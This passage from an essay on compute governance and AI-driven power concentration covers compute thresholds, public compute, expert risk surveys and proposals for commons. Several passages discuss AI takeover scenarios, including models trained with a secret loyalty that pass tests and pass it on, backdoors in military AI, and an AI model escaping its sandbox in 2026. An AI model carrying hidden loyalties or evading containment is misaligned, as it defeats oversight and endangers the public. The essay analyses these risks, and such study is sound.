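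A finished model is much harder to track. Kimi K3 takes up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive, and the 35 or so H100s needed to run it fit in a small room. Controls on compute can therefore limit how many copies of a published model people run at once, but they can hardly stop a determined group from running one.

Even training a powerful model may not need a conspicuous site. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit calculations a second. If it runs at 40% of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

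calculations per chip = 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.9 × 10²¹

chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (6.9 × 10²¹) ≈ 14,500

At 1.1 kilowatts each, these chips would draw about 16 megawatts, which is normal for a traditional data centre. A company could run them in a building that looks unremarkable from the air. The leading developers each have more than a million H100-equivalents and could not hide them, but a satellite image does not show whether a chip is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

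The threshold also becomes less effective over time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, two years of progress would reduce the 14,500 chips to about 1,800 and the 16 megawatts to 2. A government could keep lowering its threshold, but would have to watch many more organisations, most of them harmless. A compute threshold is therefore useful for finding the few companies at the frontier, but does little to control what everyone else can do a few years later.

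### Public compute and state investment

A government can also buy computing power itself, but public programmes are still very small compared with private ones. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 chips, each about as fast as an H100. OpenAI had about 320 times as much compute at the end of that year.

Britain plans to increase its public AI compute 20-fold by 2030, or about 1.8-fold a year over five years. The world's AI compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Even if that slowed to 2.5-fold, the world total would grow nearly 100-fold in the same time, and the share held by Britain's public programme would fall to about a fifth of its starting level.

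In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, built with private partners. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spend about that much on capex every 10 days. Four such sites, with chips as fast as Google's TPUv7, would have the computing power of about 920,000 H100 chips, less than Anthropic alone used at the end of 2025.

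A tax on AI computation, as Schneier and Sanders suggest, could pay for more. A 10% tax on the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on compute in 2026 would raise about $5 billion. Matching Anthropic's research compute would cost about $13 billion a year, so a public developer competing at the frontier would need a much broader tax. Developers would also pass some of the cost on to customers.

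Public compute can be useful without matching what the leading developers have. Two Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing centre used a public machine to train Apertus, a language model released in 2025, and published its parameters, training data and code. Apertus was far less capable than the leading commercial models, but outsiders could study how it was made. Universities with their own chips can also test commercial developers' safety claims without asking those developers for permission or computer time.

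State investment in a company gives the government a stake in its success. The US government agreed to buy about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX owns shares in OpenAI. A government that would lose money if a developer slowed down has another reason not to regulate it. The government may also expect favours, such as early access to a model or a data centre on its own territory.

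Whether public money spreads power depends on who decides how the compute is used. If an independent panel awards chip time to hundreds of research groups and they publish their results, more people can build and examine AI. If a ministry runs one large site and chooses the projects, most of the power moves from a company to the state. Courts and voters can hold a ministry to account in ways they can't with a private founder, but the state also has police and armed forces. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a government might want its own model so that no supplier could refuse it.

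## Whether control of computing power could become control of society

Rulers need soldiers, police and officials, and companies need staff. These people can refuse to cooperate, which limits what those in charge can do. Some researchers fear that AI will weaken this limit until a few people with enough computing power can run a country, or several, with little help or consent from anyone else.

Their argument has five steps:

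1. The amount of compute an actor controls largely determines how many capable AI workers it can run.
2. AI workers can replace people in businesses, government offices, police forces and armies.
3. Owners and rulers then need less cooperation from other people.
4. Only a few companies and governments control most of the compute.
5. Whoever is ahead can use the advantage to stay ahead, so nobody else can win the power back.

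Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* sets three conditions for a concentration of power to count as extreme: AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, that actor or group uses it to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes too entrenched to reverse. A developer that merely became very rich would meet only the first condition.

### How much of the argument already holds

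Compute largely determines how many AI workers an actor can run. At Fable 5.2's prices, an agent that does the fifty-step job every fifteen minutes costs a customer about $9.70 an hour. If 15% of that pays for computing, as it did at Anthropic in early 2026, the chips cost about $1.50 an hour. Anthropic paid at least that much for one H100-equivalent in 2024, so one H100-equivalent can run roughly one agent. The 1.74 million that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have run about 1.7 million agents, if OpenAI had used them for nothing else. Working day and night, the agents would put in as many hours as 7 million full-time employees. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but even a third of it would exceed the roughly 1.5 million people who work for Amazon, one of the world's largest employers.

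In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of Forethought, which studies how to prepare for advanced AI, pointed out that even a billionaire has trouble turning money into labour. People have particular skills, dislike some jobs and become harder to coordinate as an organisation grows. But an owner of AI can start another copy of a model at once, as long as there are chips to run it.

Whether these workers can replace people is much less certain. OpenAI's agents still can't complete most research tasks of two hours or more without help, and none of the models Epoch AI tested on its own office work met its standard for an employee. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites AI researchers' estimate of a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but several heads of AI companies expect it within a few years.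 Physical work also needs machines. *Embodied AI* (2025) warns that capable robots would add to the concentration of power, and could even help someone stage a coup. But somebody would first have to build them in large numbers, and without them even an owner with a million chips would need people to guard the data centre.

People's cooperation matters today. In 2023, OpenAI's staff helped to bring Sam Altman back within four days of his firing by threatening to leave. Their threat would have had little force if AI had been doing their jobs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) similarly argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces.

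No state has ever run without human staff, so any account of what happens when that dependence ends is conjecture. Countries that rely on oil revenue are a partial comparison. Their governments need less tax from citizens, and many are undemocratic, but Norway has a lot of oil and a healthy democracy. A government that no longer needs its people's money may still answer to them if its institutions were strong beforehand.

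The concentration of compute is well documented, though some accounts exaggerate it. Stead and Hobbs write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI estimates that the three companies held less than 60% at the end of 2025. Chip production is more concentrated. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in early 2026, and TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at around 90%.

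The evidence is weakest for the idea that a lead in AI would sustain itself. Better models do help developers build the next ones, but the lead has changed hands several times. Hadshar describes an extreme case in which a company or country outgrows the rest of the world. Suppose a company had 1% of the world economy, more than any company earns now, and doubled in size every year while everyone else grew by 3%. It would have 99% after about 14 years, or after about 40 years if it grew by 30% a year. To keep growing at either rate, it would have to buy land, electricity and equipment from others, who would raise their prices, and governments could still tax it.

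Two people who differ only moderately about each step of the argument can disagree sharply about the danger. Someone might accept that compute determines the number of AI workers and that few actors control it, but give each of the other three steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. That person should give the whole argument a 12.5% chance of being right. Someone who gives each of those three steps an 80% chance should give it a 51% chance.

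### A coup, or elections that stop mattering

A small group could seize power deliberately. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to try, and includes established democracies among the countries at risk. The danger it describes comes from AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking, not from today's agents.

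Hadshar gives three ways in which someone could gain control of an automated army:

- The army trains its AI systems to obey a particular leader instead of the law.
- A developer gives its models a secret loyalty. The models behave normally in tests, help to build later models, and pass the loyalty on.
- An attacker with much better hacking skills breaks into many military systems at once, then disables them or turns them against the government.

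The plotters might not need to control the whole army. In several past coups, a few battalions took power by persuading other forces not to intervene. But Hadshar also notes that mature democracies almost never have coups, and hopes that armies will be careful with autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's refusal to rule out using Claude in such weapons suggests that this care isn't guaranteed.

Power could also concentrate without a coup. Hadshar described to Qureshi a scenario in which America still holds elections, but they no longer affect anything important. A few party insiders choose the candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete over who will hand out the most, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A small group decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people believe.

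In this version, people would also find it harder to understand what was happening. If events moved too fast to follow without AI, journalists and judges would have to rely on AI advisers, and a slight bias in the companies' favour could influence thousands of decisions. Hadshar considers this the least studied part of the problem. She does not know how persuasive AI can become, and people might stop trusting a very biased system.

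In the 2026 elections, however, candidates backed by AI money did poorly in the close races, and voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot. This doesn't contradict Hadshar, who said she would expect only moderate concentration of power, of a kind familiar from history, if AI stopped improving. She worries about what happens once most people's work has lost its value, because they can then no longer strike or threaten to leave.

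### Market dominance and pooled capital

Economists reach a similar conclusion by studying competition. Korinek and Vipra argue that if a model could do any mental work a person can, the market for AI would be the whole economy. A company that dominated that market would probably gain unprecedented political and social power as well, so breaking it up or restraining it would protect society as well as consumers.

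Korinek and Vipra call this scenario speculative and also set out the opposite view. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that generative AI would add only 0.07% a year to growth over a decade. If he is right, they write, concentration in the AI market would be "a footnote in economic history". AI's abilities and sales have grown enormously since 2024, which makes that outcome less likely but does not show that one company will dominate.

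A third version does not depend on anyone having a better model. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) starts from the fact that copying information costs almost nothing. Suppose a university publishes a formula for a better battery. In the past, a small firm with clever engineers might have been the first to see its value. If every company has AI that can understand the formula within an hour, whoever can afford to build the factory wins.

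Investors would then do best by pooling their money and letting a few people, or AI agents, decide how to use it. The larger pool would earn more and attract more money. Vincent and colleagues call the extreme result a "capital singularity", in which one or very few actors hold most of the world's financial and market power. They expect such actors to be unsafe, because investors who cared about safety would have been outcompeted by those who didn't.

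When Anthropic listed on the stock market, the public bought shares that carry almost no say in the company. The listing's popularity shows how willingly investors hand over decisions, but it doesn't prove that larger pools of money earn higher returns. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that this has been an open question, since small funds sometimes beat large ones, and they predict that AI will settle it.

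Their remedy is for journalists, researchers, artists and others to bargain jointly over the use of their work in AI, through organisations they trust. Competition authorities would have to confirm that this is legal. The bargaining would succeed only if developers needed new human work badly enough. Korinek and Vipra cite a 2024 estimate that about 70% of the training data for GPT-5 would be synthetic, meaning generated by AI models. The more synthetic data developers can use, the less pressure a writers' strike would put on them.

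### What 272 experts thought

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

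For each risk in their field, the experts estimated how likely each of five levels of harm was by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), with the probabilities adding up to 100%. They did this once assuming nobody took further measures against AI risks, and once assuming people took practical, cost-effective ones.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, no further measures | Chance with practical measures |
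|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing between developers) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Practical measures reduced the danger from racing by more than half, but the danger from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. One expert explained that the companies building AI are often the best placed to profit from it, an advantage that is hard to reverse with technical measures alone.

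The 18% covers more than the chance that a small group takes over society, because the category also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. A catastrophe could mean "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", but it could also mean more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, an amount that the four biggest data-centre builders spend in about six weeks. An expert who expected AI to cause a large economic loss but no dictatorship could reasonably have given a high number.

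The experts may also have been more worried than most. Some of them volunteered, they rated only risks they already worked on, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The 95% interval for the 18% estimate, 12.1% to 24.8%, covers only how much the panel's average might vary with a different group of similar experts. It doesn't correct for any general tendency among such experts to be too worried.

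The panel held governments and developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for nearly every risk, and considered ordinary users and the public most vulnerable. It considered the companies that supply compute and data among the least vulnerable and gave them comparatively little responsibility. If the five-step argument is right about how much control of compute matters, the experts may have assigned too little responsibility to the owners of data centres.

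### Objections and replies

Rivalry among developers makes it hard for any one of them to dominate, but it is much weaker protection against a small group ruling together. If OpenAI tried to dictate terms to a government, the government could turn to Anthropic or Google, whose models are about as good. But Hadshar argues that competition between a handful of organisations does not necessarily protect everybody else. Each could replace its own staff with AI, and together they could acquire the influence that voters used to have. They might even divide the world between them and build AI systems to enforce the agreement forever, though she is not sure this is technically possible.

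Governments also have armies and police. A data centre is large, easy to find and impossible to move, so a government can cut off its electricity or take it over. As long as soldiers and police are human, a company has little hope of resisting. But the government may be the one seizing power, and a more automated army may be less firmly under the government's control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders and cyberattacks among the ways to take over military AI. The court that sided with the Pentagon against Anthropic was similarly concerned about a supplier's influence over its own models.

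Most of the companies that own compute don't control everything it is used for. At Project Rainier, for example, neither Amazon nor Anthropic could use Claude and the chips there for a private purpose without getting the other's help or breaking a contract. An owner could still cripple a developer by withdrawing its chips, as SpaceX could do to Anthropic with three months' notice, but this wouldn't give the owner the developer's model. Google is the important exception, because it owns the chips, the data centres and Gemini.

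Open-weight models let anybody with enough chips run a capable AI, and the best ones are only months behind the leaders. Vincent and colleagues answer that developers may widen this gap, and that making money from an open model still takes capital. The number of chips also matters, because a hyperscaler with a million chips can run a thousand times as many AI agents as a university with 1,000 chips running the same model. This advantage is enormous for research or for lobbying every member of a parliament individually, but hardly matters to someone who wants a second opinion on a news story. Open models may therefore do more to keep people well informed than to spread economic power.

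AI systems might also disobey their owners. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. A dictator can jail or frighten an official, but not an AI agent, and automation would leave the dictator with many unemployed and angry citizens. Hadshar accepts that fear of unreliable AI could deter people from using it to seize power, and an OpenAI model's escape from its sandbox in 2026 suggests the fear is reasonable. But AI's unreliability is a poor safeguard for the public. An AI that ignores a dictator may ignore everyone else too, and someone reckless enough to attempt a coup may not be deterred. The safeguard also disappears as developers get better at making AI obey.

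Nearly everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful now, so they have good reason to band together against it. Hadshar sees this as a source of hope but doubts that it is enough, because people can only act in time if they notice what is happening, and those gaining power will try to hide it.

### Fewer developers or more

Some people concerned with AI safety would prefer fewer developers. A developer without rivals has less reason to rush, inspectors have fewer sites to watch, and fewer people have access to a model that could help make a biological weapon. If a single country led by a wide margin, the risk of war between great powers might also fall. Hadshar takes these advantages seriously, but points out that the struggle to become the sole winner could itself cause a race or a war. Regulation and international agreements could reduce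 the same dangers without putting anyone in sole charge.

A simple calculation illustrates each side's reasoning. Suppose every developer with a dangerous model has a 1% chance each year of letting criminals steal it, and that if one developer tries to seize power, each of the others has a 50% chance of noticing and stopping the attempt.

| Developers | Yearly chance of a theft | Chance that nobody stops a seizure of power |
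|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 3 | 3% | 25% |
| 5 | 5% | 6% |
| 30 | 26% | almost 0% |

With these numbers, the first few rivals provide most of the protection against a seizure of power, and the next 25 mainly increase the chance of theft. The percentages are invented, so the table can't be used to work out the best number of developers. Its results also depend on the developers failing independently. If they all rent from the same cloud company or use the same flawed test for secret loyalties, five developers may provide little more protection than one.

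*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, argues against centralising AI, even for safety. It notes that governments have often used threats to justify taking away freedoms. Some of those threats were real, such as Soviet spies in the McCarthy era and terrorists before Edward Snowden's leaks, but the essay argues that in hindsight the loss of liberty was not worth it. It also questions whether a few people given temporary power would give it back. It accepts that safeguards are needed, but argues that people should judge them by evidence instead of trying to remove every imaginable risk.

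*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) favours neither concentrated nor wide access. Concentrated access can give a few organisations too much authority, while wide access can make dangerous abilities hard to monitor. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe from concentration therefore has to explain how the organisations' influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. Predictions of catastrophe from wide access need the same kind of explanation.

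Oversight can also move power instead of reducing it. Hadshar gives the example of audits that search models for secret loyalties, which would make it harder for a company to stage a coup. But a well-meaning company might have hidden a way to switch its model off if a government abused the model, and the audit would remove that too. Giving several bodies with different interests access to the best models would avoid some of this problem. If Congress and independent auditors had the same AI as the president and the developers, each could check what the others were doing. This could work even with only three or four developers, and it would spread dangerous abilities much less than publishing the models would.

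### A public research commons or many separate checks

In the essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski argues that scientists can now work at the frontier of AI only by joining one of a few secretive companies, which decide what research is allowed. As a public alternative, he wants governments, charities and companies to pay for a research commons with frontier-scale compute, the latest models and top researchers. He bases the idea on the early internet, whose designers kept its basic technology open so that anyone could build on it without permission.

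Konwinski admits the commons would not match the budgets of the largest developers. He hopes smaller budgets would push researchers towards new designs and safety methods that the companies overlook. The commons could give the public independent experts, even if the companies still had most of the AI workers. It would also be another place a dangerous model could leak from.

A compute commons is hard to create for the same reasons that compute is easy to regulate. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that an owner can easily measure the use of chips and refuse access to them, so companies tend to keep compute to themselves. The paper also describes federated learning, which shares learning instead of hardware. Each member, such as a hospital or university, trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends only the changes to the model, not the data, to a coordinator, which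 averages them into a common model. But the members still need enough chips between them, and large models are slow and awkward to train across many sites.

In Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers criticises activists who want the communities affected by AI to own and govern small models. He argues that it is often unclear who belongs to the community, that the people who attend meetings may not represent the rest, and that someone still has to pay for the compute and settle disputes. He is more interested in who can refuse AI than in who builds it, and he prefers the approach of the American constitution, which divides authority so that no institution controls everything.

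Chalmers also draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, forests and water for centuries. The successful ones let the people who used a resource govern it, and had several overlapping ways to catch rule-breakers. In eastern Spain, farmers' associations share out the water in each canal, and a court in Valencia settles their disputes. For AI, a medical licensing body could reject an unsafe diagnostic tool, an insurer could charge more to doctors who used it, and a public hospital could refuse to buy it. The state would handle problems that no profession can solve, such as protecting the most dangerous models from theft.

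These checks could begin immediately, since most of the institutions already exist and need no new law. But a commenter on the essay points out that a profession may call AI unsafe when it really wants to protect its members' jobs. Chalmers himself accepts that a handful of companies would still make the most powerful models, however many such bodies there were.

The larger problem is that his checks depend on people still doing the work. A medical body has influence over AI companies because it represents doctors whom hospitals need. If AI could treat most patients, hospitals would need far fewer doctors and the medical body would have less bargaining power. Konwinski's commons is less vulnerable to this, because a public institution with its own chips could still run AI workers after human labour had lost much of its value. Its independence would then depend on whoever paid for the chips.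 That is a reason to give it several funders and to let separate bodies, of the kind Chalmers describes, decide how to use the chips.
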